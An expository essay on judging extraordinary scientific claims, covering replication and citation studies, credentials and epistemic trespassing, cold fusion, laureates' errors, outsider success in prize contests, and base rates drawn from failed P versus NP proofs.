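In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that more heavily cited findings tended to be less reliable. They collected citation counts for 80 papers from psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science* that earlier projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the ones that succeeded. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it persisted when they adjusted for the field, the number of authors and several features of the experiments. It also persisted after the replications were published, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

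Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They point out that experts who bet on the replications predicted fairly well which papers would fail. The reviewers could presumably have predicted this too, but they approved the papers anyway. This explanation fits the data, but the study can't show that interest caused the lower standards.

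Other studies suggest that citation counts are less misleading, though still not very informative. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 190 replication attempts and found no clear relationship between a paper's citations and whether it replicated. Their sample came mostly from psychology, whereas Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's estimate of the citation gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. Scientists do react to failed replications, though slowly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failures reduced their citations by 14%.

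In systems biology, which builds mathematical models of living things, reproducible work is by contrast cited more. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that models from 2013 to 2020 received about 30% more citations if other people could reproduce their results. But reproducing a published model's output is an easier test than getting the same result from new data.

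A study can have thousands of citations without anyone having repeated it. Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, searched for replications of 89 medical studies that each had more than 2,000 citations. They found replications that met their criteria for only 24 of the studies.

### Journals, universities and prizes

Scientists usually rank journals by *impact factor*, roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent papers get. Brembs reviewed the evidence and found little sign that papers in higher-ranking journals are more reliable, even though the most prestigious journals reject the great majority of submissions. In a comparison of computer models of molecules, those in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and some other leading journals were worse than average, even after adjusting for the difficulty of each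 molecule. Across 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranking journals had smaller samples and exaggerated the links more. Among 2,671 reports of animal experiments, authors in higher-ranking journals were less likely to report assigning the animals to groups at random.

Some of the evidence favors prestigious journals. Brembs cites one study that found fewer duplicated images in these journals, and four medical studies, two of which found that their papers met more of the criteria for good evidence. Dougherty and Horne checked the statistics in 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles. Errors that changed whether a result counted as significant fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the lowest-ranking journals to just under 2 per 100 in the highest. Most of that drop occurred among the lower-ranking journals, and journals with impact factors above 2 hardly differed.

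*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) reports that top journals have the highest retraction rates. This is weak evidence against those journals, because more people read them and may catch more of the mistakes. Brembs doubts that wider readership explains much of the difference in retraction rates, but prefers to judge journals by the papers they haven't retracted.

University prestige doesn't seem to predict whether psychology findings replicate. Wu and colleagues found no relationship between an author's university and their model's estimates of replicability, and Dougherty and Horne found none with the results of actual replications.

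None of these studies examined prizes. A major prize usually rewards a discovery that other people have confirmed, so its winner has been right about something important at least once. But a prize doesn't show how often the winner was wrong. Suppose a bold physicist announces 40% of the real effects they look for and 4% of the false ones, while a cautious physicist announces 10% and 1%. If they investigate the same number of ideas, the bold physicist will make four times as many real discoveries and is much more likely to win a prize, even though an announcement from either one has a likelihood ratio of 10.

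### From a measured difference to a likelihood ratio

To use any of these results in the odds formula, we need to know how much more an announcement is worth from one scientist than from another. Suppose scientists A and B each publish a set of findings. Let $o_A$ be the typical odds of A's ideas before A tests them, and $L_A$ the likelihood ratio of an announcement by A. The odds that a published finding of A's is true are then $o_A L_A$. The same holds for B, so

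$$\frac{\text{odds for A's findings}}{\text{odds for B's findings}} = \frac{o_A}{o_B}\times\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Replication studies estimate the left side. We want the last factor, which we can get only if A and B test equally plausible ideas. Otherwise, a scientist who tests only safe ideas will look more careful than one who tests risky ones.

Dougherty and Horne's analysis of 100 psychology replications comes close to what we need. They related each finding's replication success to its first author's citation count, controlling for how surprising other researchers considered the finding, which helps keep $o_A/o_B$ near 1. Each additional citation was associated with a change of −0.00005 in the natural logarithm of the odds of replication. Their analysis gives a 95% probability that the true value lies between −0.0002 and 0.00005.

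Suppose A has 6,000 citations and B has 1,000. Multiplying the difference of 5,000 by −0.00005 gives −0.25, the logarithm of a ratio of odds. The ratio itself is $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78. The same steps for the two ends of the interval give 0.37 and 1.28. The odds for A's announcement are therefore about 0.8 times the odds for B's, but the true figure could easily be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.3.

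These ratios are small. In the large psychology project that supplied these replications, 39% of the experiments gave a significant result the second time. If B's findings replicate at that rate, their odds are 39 to 61. Multiplying those odds by 1.28, the most favorable figure for A, gives a replication rate of 45%, and multiplying them by 0.37 gives 19%.

The same arithmetic works for Dougherty and Horne's other coefficients. The first two rows are based on all 190 replication attempts, with each measure analyzed separately. The other rows are based on the 100 attempts from psychology, with the measures analyzed together.

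| Difference between two findings | Ratio of the odds of replication | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many citations to the paper | 1.17 | 0.72 to 1.91 |
| A journal with twice the impact factor | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| 5,000 more citations to the first author | 0.78 | 0.37 to 1.28 |
| One point more for the prestige of the institution | 1.01 | 0.73 to 1.32 |
| One point more for how surprising the finding is | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

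The penalty for publication in a higher-ranking journal may not be real, because Dougherty and Horne's Bayes factor slightly favored no effect. Higher-ranking journals also published slightly more surprising findings, so a reader who has already lowered the odds because a claim is surprising would count some of that surprise twice by lowering them again because of the journal.

Surprise is a judgment about the claim, and a one-point increase in it roughly halves the odds. The evidence for this is also modest, but it fits the earlier argument that readers should start with the claim's own plausibility.

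SCORE's results imply likelihood ratios of about the same size. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared several tests of whether findings hold up with other possible signs of credibility, and the median correlation, ignoring direction, was only 0.08. Suppose that half of all findings replicate, and that some sign of credibility follows equally wide bell curves among the findings that replicate and those that don't. A correlation of $r$ then puts the centers of the two curves $2r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations apart, which is 0.16 when $r$ is 0.08. A finding that scores one standard deviation above average has a likelihood ratio of about $e^{0.16}$, or 1.17, and a finding three standard deviations above average has a ratio of only 1.6.

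People who assessed the findings directly did better. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication results. If they were equally accurate on findings that replicated and findings that didn't, a favorable forecast had a likelihood ratio of 76/24 (about 3.2) for one group and 78/22 (about 3.5) for the other.

### A record of earlier claims

The most relevant credential is a record of claims that other people have checked. Suppose independent teams have tried to replicate 20 of a scientist's findings and 18 held up. If we start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected rate for the next finding is 19/22, or 86%, which is odds of about 6 to 1. In a field where half of all findings replicate, those odds are about six times an average colleague's, as long as both test equally plausible ideas, and this difference is far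 larger than any in the table.

Very few scientists have such a record, because other people rarely repeat their work. If only 24 of the 89 most cited medical studies had a suitable replication, a typical researcher has probably had one or two studies repeated at most. One successful replication out of one gives an expected success rate of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1.

Records of failure are easier to find. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) matched a database of retractions with the careers of 217,097 scientists, most of them in the top 2% of their subfield by a composite measure of citations. Of these scientists, 7,083 (3.3%) had at least one retraction, compared with 13.8% of the 1,000 top-ranked scientists.

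Famous scientists seem more likely to have had a retraction. About 138 of the 7,083 scientists with a retraction were in the top 1,000, or 1.9%, compared with 862 of the 210,014 others, or 0.4%. So learning that someone is in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds that they have had a retraction by 4.7. But those odds cover a whole career, and we want the odds for the next paper. Scientists with retractions had published a median of 270 papers, against 160 for the others, and they also tended to have more coauthors, whose mistakes they might not catch. If every paper has the same small chance of being retracted, people who write more papers will have more retractions without being any less careful. Output alone could explain the higher odds for the top 1,000 if they had published about four and a half times as many papers as the rest.

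Differences in output probably explain only part of why retractions cluster. If retractions were spread randomly and at equal rates among these scientists, about 120 would have two or more. In fact, 1,710 do, nearly a quarter of those with at least one. Some of the clustering also arises because investigators who find one bad paper then search the rest of the author's work. Even so, a retraction seems to be a warning about an author's other papers, especially if it involved misconduct.

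That warning still applies to highly cited scientists. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* found that several authors with many retractions were among the most cited scientists over their careers, but only a minority still were in the most recent year.

The reason for the retraction matters too. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that an author who promptly withdraws a mistaken paper is behaving responsibly. Other scientists seem to agree. Lu and colleagues found that after a single retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers by other people, but there was no such loss when authors had reported the error themselves. This is sensible, because an author who looks for their own mistakes probably has a lower false-report rate.

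### Ordinary findings and extraordinary claims

These measurements compare professional scientists with one another. Nearly everyone in the samples had research training and had published in a recognized journal, and none were hobbyists. We therefore can't use the measurements to judge whether the physicist's announcement should count 25 times as much as the hobbyist's, as it did in the invented example. But they suggest that once we know someone is a working physicist, it matters little whether they have 50 papers or 200, or whether they work at a famous university.

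Most of the replications also come from psychology and other social sciences, and physics may differ. In Ioannidis and colleagues' data, 1.8% of highly cited physicists and astronomers had a retraction, compared with 4.8% of highly cited researchers in clinical medicine. That could mean physicists make fewer serious errors, or that their journals retract fewer papers.

A more serious limit is that the studies concern ordinary findings. When a small effect in psychology fails to replicate, the original researchers may have had an unlucky sample. A false claim that energy isn't conserved is more likely to come from a hidden fault in the equipment, self-deception or fraud. Someone with an excellent record of avoiding unlucky samples can still have little protection against these other problems.

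Credentials might matter more for extraordinary claims, because a well-known scientist has more to lose by being wrong and so may check more carefully before making one. They might also matter less, because a famous scientist may find it easier to publish a strange result and colleagues may be slower to point out any mistake in it. Testing this would take a large set of extraordinary claims, both true and false, from people with different records. True ones are so rare that a random sample of 190, the number of replications Dougherty and Horne had, might well include none.

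## Expertise inside and outside the claimant's field

If all two hundred of the physicist's papers are about the atmospheres of stars, the physicist may never have measured how much power a motor draws. An electrical engineer would check the phase of the alternating current first, and would probably know of earlier machines that fooled their inventors in this way. Specialists know the usual mistakes in their field and the evidence against a claim, so they are less likely to make the claim if it is false. This is a good reason to doubt, as Salmon does, that competent scientists lend much plausibility to ideas outside their specialty.

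Expertise is only one part of reliability. Madsen and colleagues distinguish it from trustworthiness, the intention to give accurate information. A carpenter may know a lot about wood but nothing about neurosurgery, and one with surplus wood to sell may recommend it for a job it doesn't suit. Honesty probably carries over from one subject to another much better than expertise does.

In the earlier invented figures, the physicist had a false-report rate of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 50. An equally honest astronomer might have the same 0.2% chance of fraud, but a 15% chance of honest error and a 4.8% chance of self-deception. These add up to a false-report rate of 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. That is higher than the hobbyist's 2 but only a tenth of the physicist's.

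### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are much less useful when one of the experts contradicts nearly everyone else in the field.

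Laypeople usually can't check an expert's premises, so they have to judge arguments indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are. People also set a starting probability before studying the arguments closely, so the arguments can contribute little to it.

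Agreement among other experts counts against a lone claimant, whose credentials still count, but less than usual. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because universities certify people who have mastered a field's methods and accept its fundamental facts. If a physicist announces an energy device that contradicts one of those facts, the degree is still evidence that the physicist learned the methods, but the people who awarded it would probably not endorse the device.

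Evidence of interests and biases remains useful. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson can often find out whether an inventor is selling shares. But a whole field can share a bias, for example if its funding depends on a theory, and outsiders have trouble detecting that.

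Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A track record doesn't depend on what the rest of the field thinks, so it still counts when no one else agrees with the claimant. For a lone claimant, though, the most relevant record is of earlier disagreements with the field, because being right along with everyone else doesn't show that someone can tell when everyone else is wrong.

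*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople reliably reach better judgments by assessing the experts. This doubt is most serious when a field is evenly divided. The choice is easier for laypeople when almost all the specialists agree, provided that the specialists didn't simply copy one another.

### One specialist against the rest

Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why copying matters. Suppose two people, $X$ and $Y$, both believe a claim $H$. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

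$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for each person's belief in the claim. The second fraction is 1 if $Y$ is just as likely to follow $X$ when the claim is false as when it is true, and $Y$'s agreement then adds nothing. It makes no difference whether $Y$ follows $X$ always or only 40% of the time. For $Y$'s opinion to count, $Y$ must have some chance of catching a mistake that $X$ missed, either by doing a separate experiment or by examining $X$'s reasons critically.

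The same reasoning applies to dissent. Suppose eleven specialists inspect the energy device, and each would endorse a working device half the time and a useless one 1% of the time. One endorses it and ten reject it. The endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 50, and each rejection has a ratio of 50/99, or about 0.51. The combined likelihood ratio depends on how the ten reached their opinions.

| How the ten dissenters decided | Ratio for their dissent | Ratio for all eleven opinions |
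|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 0.0011 | 0.054 |
| As above, but with a 10% chance of a shared assumption that makes them all reject any such device | 0.11 | 5.5 |
| Nine copied the first | 0.51 | 25 |

If the dissenters are independent, the eleven opinions together reduce the odds to about one-nineteenth of what they were, and six dissenters would have been enough to outweigh the endorsement. If nine of them copied the first, the odds rise by a factor of 25. If there is even a 10% chance that the dissenters share an assumption, no number of them can lower the odds by more than a factor of ten.

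Goldman thinks scientists are often at least partly independent, since they have reasons to criticize one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could assume independence unless we have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field so often learn from the same third person. When almost all the experts agree, their number may be enough to decide which side to believe, but in a closer split the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent.

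Specialists who reject the device only because energy is conserved should be left out of this calculation. The intrinsic odds already include that reason, so including their dissent would count it twice. The endorsement multiplies the odds by 50 only if the inventor didn't choose whom to quote. In a field with 1,000 specialists like these, about ten would endorse a useless device, so an inventor who asked all of them could almost certainly find an endorsement.

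### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) defines trespassing as experts passing judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. Ballantyne takes expertise to mean having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack the evidence, the skill or both. Ballantyne doesn't object to outsiders investigating a question, but thinks they shouldn't be confident of the answer.

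Many questions belong to several fields. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so almost any specialist who answers alone is trespassing on other fields. Ballantyne argues that people who notice they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have one of three defenses.

The first defense of trespassing is that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills. Ballantyne uses it to dismiss astrology. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this defense will convince only people who already think the field is worthless. The second defense is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question, but if so, it is odd that the other experts are still arguing about it.

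The third defense is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Skills sometimes do, but psychologists have found that this happens less often than people expect. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after its depth was changed. But children in Brazil who did arithmetic easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. Trespassers may not notice when their skills fail to carry over, because they often lack the knowledge they would need to see their mistake.

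Skills can also partly carry over to other fields. When high school students and professional historians interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, historians of America did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. This fits the invented ratios, which give the astronomer's word more weight than the hobbyist's but much less than that of a physicist who knows power measurement.

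The second defense is stronger than Ballantyne suggests when it rests on a deep generalization. A chemist who rejects homeopathy is judging a medical question without medical training, but the calculation that dilution removes the original molecules is chemistry, and medical knowledge would not change it. A doctor who claims that water has a memory has no comparable defense. A trespasser who relies on well-tested laws is therefore in a much better position than one who contradicts them.

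*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* criticizes Ballantyne for starting from anecdotes and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The first criticism seems fair, because Ballantyne gives no figures for how often trespassers are wrong. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne similarly recommends working with a colleague from the other field who can test the idea.

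### Cold fusion

In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Both were electrochemists, as Scientific American's *Back to Square One* notes. They had used palladium electrodes to run a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. A nuclear reaction releases at least a million times as much energy as a chemical one, according to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), so a large enough surplus of heat would suggest a nuclear reaction.

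Measuring the heat from an electrochemical cell was within their field, but fusion belonged to nuclear physics, and physicists knew what else fusion in the cell should have produced. Physics Today (1989) explained that heat alone doesn't prove fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always either release a neutron or make tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the two outcomes are about equally common.

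The two reactions release an average of about 3.65 million electron volts, or $5.8\times10^{-13}$ joules. One watt of heat would therefore take about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, and half of them would release a neutron. That many neutrons would have put anyone standing near the cell in serious danger. Fleischmann and Pons reported only about 40,000 neutrons a second. They suggested that an unknown nuclear process made most of the heat, which would mean that nuclear physicists had missed something very large.

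Even the figure of 40,000 was probably a mistake. The chemists had offered a peak in the gamma rays as evidence of neutrons, but physicists at MIT pointed out that the peak was narrower than the chemists' detector could have recorded. *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989) reports a search that found nothing above the natural background. Its estimate of the neutron flux was about a million times lower than the chemists' figure, and at least 50 times lower than that of Steven Jones, a physicist who had separately claimed a much weaker form of cold fusion. Jones was apparently wrong too, but the effect he claimed was thousands of times smaller than the chemists'.

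Several of the MIT physicists also joined the kind of collaboration Ballantyne recommends. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, a team of chemists, fusion researchers and nuclear engineers, repeated the experiment and found neither excess heat nor fusion products (*Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*).

Official reviewers were also unconvinced. In July 1989, a panel advising the US Department of Energy called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. A second government review in 2004 found the evidence inconclusive. Four outside scientists who reviewed the Utah work saw evidence of excess heat, but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*.

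A listener in March 1989 could have treated the announcement as two claims. Fleischmann and Pons deserved a specialist's likelihood ratio for the heat and one closer to the astronomer's for the neutrons. The heat claim also turned out to be doubtful, so working inside their field didn't fully protect them from error. But their largest mistakes concerned radiation, which they had much less experience measuring.

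### Laureates outside their subject

Julian Schwinger, who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics, also worked on cold fusion. He resigned from the American Physical Society after repeatedly failing to publish his papers on it. The chapter *Nobelists Gone Wild*, by the psychologists Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021), includes him among 21 science laureates with strange ideas.

The best-known case is the chemist Linus Pauling, who believed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron gave 10 grams a day to 100 patients with advanced cancer, and reported that these patients lived three to four times as long as 1,000 others from the same hospital. But the researchers hadn't matched the two groups for age or stage of disease. A specialist in clinical trials would have worried about this first, because healthier patients live longer whatever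 they take. Three double-blind trials at the Mayo Clinic later found no benefit, but Pauling dismissed the results.

Lilienfeld and colleagues take such cases as evidence that critical thinking is often specific to a subject. They acknowledge that researchers disagree. For example, teaching people that larger samples give steadier results does help them with everyday problems.

We can't use these lists to estimate how often laureates go wrong, because their compilers searched for laureates who had. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined an earlier list of 16 names in *Nobelprissjukan* (Folkvett, 2020). Those 16 are 2.7% of the just over 600 science laureates, which Hansson doesn't consider especially high given how common such ideas are in society. Lilienfeld and colleagues agree that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to them than other scientists.

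To set a starting probability, we would need to know what share of laureates' claims outside their field turn out to be true. A list of failures leaves out people like the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, whose 1944 book on biology helped inspire the search for the structure of DNA. The list also includes Egas Moniz for promoting lobotomy, which was within his field and won him the prize.

### When outsiders do better

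The strongest evidence in favor of outsiders comes from contests. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive, with cash prizes for solutions. The companies' own laboratories had failed to solve most of them. Outside solvers solved 49 of the 166.

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step away was associated with about 3.3% higher odds of winning, or about 21% from one end of the scale to the other. The estimate is imprecise and relies on the solvers' own judgment of distance, but it doesn't suggest that outsiders did worse. Jeppesen and Lakhani explain the result by arguing that insiders share the same approaches, while an outsider may bring one that nobody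 has tried. They cite a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve a problem that a company's chemical engineers could not.

This is compatible with distrusting outsiders' claims, because most entries in these contests failed. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average, roughly 1,600 in all, and only 75 won. The companies had also chosen problems that insiders' usual methods had failed to solve, which gave outsiders an advantage they wouldn't have on an ordinary question. Most of the solvers surveyed had doctorates, and their solutions didn't need to overturn established science. A company could also check each solution against criteria it had set in advance, so it didn't have to trust the solver.

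Outsiders can make many of the discoveries in a field even if most of their claims are false. Suppose insiders make 1,000 claims, of which 10% are true, and outsiders make 10,000, of which 1% are true. Each group then makes 100 discoveries. A historian who looked only at the discoveries would find that half came from outsiders, but 99% of outsiders' claims would still be false.

Some outsiders do succeed. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, thought only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, found the practical solution by building a clock that kept accurate time on a ship. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy, but he was working in his own trade, and the board could test the clock by sending it on a voyage.

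Alfred Wegener is a harder case. He was a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy, and in 1912 he proposed that the continents had once been joined and since drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when seafloor surveys provided strong evidence for it. Some of their objections were sound. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, and Harold Jeffreys, to whom Shimony credits the tempering condition, showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also estimated that Greenland was moving by more than ten meters a year, but the real figure is about two centimeters.

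We might expect an outsider to make these kinds of mistakes, but they concerned how the continents moved and how fast, and Wegener was right that they had moved. His evidence came from fossils, rocks, ancient climates and the shapes of coastlines. No single field covered all of it, so many of the geologists who confidently rejected drift were also trespassing by Ballantyne's standard.

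## Counting earlier claims of the same kind

A geologist who heard about Wegener's theory in 1912 could have asked how often sweeping theories by outsiders turn out to be true. The answer would be a *base rate*, the share of claims that turned out true in a *reference class*, which is the group of past cases someone chooses to count. Base rates are useful because they depend on what happened to earlier claims, not on how strange the new one sounds. But the same claim belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can be very different.

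The hobbyist's energy device is a machine that supposedly puts out more energy than it takes in, and no machine of that kind has ever worked. But it is also an amateur's invention and has magnets in it, and plenty of amateur inventions and machines with magnets do work.

### Why every theory of probability has this problem

The philosopher Alan Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that we can classify an event in several ways, and that its probability can change depending on which we choose. Philosophers usually treat this as an objection to frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of the same problem.

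The classical interpretation divides probability equally among the possibilities, so the answer depends on how someone lists them. If the only two possibilities listed are that the device works and that it doesn't, the probability that it works is 1 in 2. If the list contains a working device and nineteen kinds of measurement error, the probability is 1 in 20. The logical interpretation treats probability as a relation between a claim and some evidence, so someone has to decide what the evidence includes. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical setup to produce a result, so someone has to decide what counts as the same setup.

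Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid choosing a class by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. But their theory then gives no guidance about what to believe. If they add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to choose a class again.

Hájek responds that probabilities are always conditional on something. The probability that the device works given that it is an invention and the probability that it works given that it supposedly creates energy are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. This explains why there are several numbers, but a journal editor still has to choose one, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that, when judging an individual case, calling the number a degree of belief doesn't help until we know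 which facts should constrain it.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions, although they can't solve it for any single case. An editor with records of 10,000 submissions could test which classes best predicted past results, but nobody has records of that many well-documented claims to have overturned physics.

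### An amateur's theory of all disease

In *Anyone with the medical knowledge to evaluate an extraordinary claim?*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, the choice of class led to estimates at least 10,000 times apart. A member of another forum had devised a new theory of medicine, which one participant described as tracing every medical complaint, from autism to backache, to a shortage of micronutrients found in ordinary food. This participant put the chance that the theory's author was not a crackpot at only about one in ten million.

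The participant defended that figure by multiplying the probabilities of three things:

- $A$: all medical complaints have this one cause.
- $B$: medical science has been fundamentally wrong for at least a century.
- $C$: this man, of all people, was the one to work it out.

Another participant objected that these are not independent. The probability that all three are true is

$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A, B)$$

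Each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier claims being true. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 on their own, and $C$ has a probability of 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. But if a shortage of micronutrients causes every disease, medical science must have been wrong about most of them, so $B$ is almost certain given $A$. And if the theory is true and this man is proposing it, he has very probably worked it out. The product is then close to 1 in 1,000, the probability of $A$ alone.

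The first participant accepted the correction but still thought the chance of being wrong was trivial. That seems right, because 1 in 1,000 is much too high for $A$. Antibiotics cure infections without supplying any nutrients, and geneticists have traced Huntington's disease to a single gene. The theory conflicts with so many findings like these that one in ten million is easy to defend as its intrinsic plausibility, and may even be generous. The mistake was to count the conflict with medical science in both $A$ and $B$.

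Another participant supported the same number with a count. There were about 6 billion people alive, and they would probably see fewer than 600 fundamental changes of scientific theory in their lifetimes. Dividing 600 by 6 billion gives one in ten million. The participant added that the man's lack of training and incoherent sentences should lower the number further.

A critic replied that this was the wrong reference class. The count gives the probability that a living person makes a breakthrough, but the discussion was about someone who claimed to have made one. The critic guessed that about 1 in 100 people who make such a claim are right, or at least 1 in 1,000.

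The critic is right about the class. If everyone who makes a breakthrough announces it, then

$$P(\text{breakthrough}\mid\text{claim})=\frac{P(\text{breakthrough})}{P(\text{claim})}$$

The count left out how many people claim a fundamental breakthrough. If one person in 10,000 does so at some point in their life, there will be 600,000 claimants, and 600 of them, or 1 in 1,000, will be right. With the same 600 correct claimants, the proportion is 1 in 100 if one person in 100,000 makes such a claim, and 1 in 10,000 if one person in 1,000 does. The critic's guess therefore depends on how common such claims are, and nobody in the discussion had counted them.

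The critic's class is also still too broad, because it includes breakthroughs of every kind. A theory that replaces nearly all of medicine should get a starting probability well below the class average. But a rate among claimants already includes the effect of the announcement, as Salmon's success rates do, so multiplying it by the announcement's likelihood ratio would count the announcement twice.

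### 116 papers on P versus NP

Mathematics has some unusually good counts of claims, because mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct. One of the best concerns the P versus NP problem, which asks whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but filling in a very large one seems to be much harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer to the P versus NP problem.

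*The P-versus-NP page*, by the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger (2016), lists papers that tried to settle whether P equals NP. It has 116 entries, from 1986 to September 2016, and MDWiki's *Gerhard J. Woeginger* gives the same total. By Woeginger's labels, 61 entries claim that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. One claims both, depending on the axioms, three claim that the answer is unprovable or undecidable, and two have no label. The question was still open in early December 2026, so none of these papers had settled it.

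The count needs a few adjustments. One entry is an April Fool's joke by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, and another offers evidence without claiming a proof. Several people appear more than once. Anatoly Plotnikov claimed to show that P equals NP in 1996 and again in 2007, then claimed to show in 2011 that it doesn't. Success also has to mean a valid proof, not just a correct conclusion. Either P equals NP or it doesn't, so dozens of these authors have presumably reached the right conclusion with proofs that failed.

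Zero successes in 116 attempts is a rate of zero, but nobody should conclude that success is impossible. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, attracted false proofs for many decades, and then a correct one appeared in 2026. Laplace's *rule of succession*, the standard rule in Palonen's example, gives a way to avoid zero. It treats every success rate $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, then averages over the rates that remain plausible after the evidence. After $n$ failures and no successes, the average is

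$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

For 116 failures, this gives 1/118, or about 0.8%. Removing the joke and the paper that claims no proof raises it only to 1/116, but choosing a different class changes it much more.

| Class of claims on the list | Failures | Probability for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 116 | 1 in 118 |
| P equals NP | 61 | 1 in 63 |
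| P doesn't equal NP | 49 | 1 in 51 |
| The answer is unprovable | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| The answer is undecidable | 1 | 1 in 3 |

These figures can't all be sensible. The rule gives the highest probability to a claim that the question is undecidable, because only one person on the list had claimed this. Almost any claim has some unique feature, so someone who wanted a high probability could narrow the class of earlier claims until it was nearly empty.

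### Why 1 in 118 is too generous

Even the figure for the whole list is much too high, mainly because the rule gives a probability of 1/2 before anyone has made an attempt. Anyone who used it in 1986 would have given the first paper on the list an even chance of solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

The 116 failures aren't enough to correct such an optimistic start. If 1 claim in 118 were right, a run of 116 failures would happen about 37% of the time. If one in a million were right, it would happen more than 99.9% of the time. So the list favors the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. The count can rule out high rates, such as 1 in 10, but it can hardly distinguish between low ones.

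Someone with a more realistic starting point would learn little from the list. Suppose they thought the success rate was equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 in 1,000. Their probability for the first claim would be 1 in 2,000, and after 116 failures it would fall only to about 1 in 2,040.

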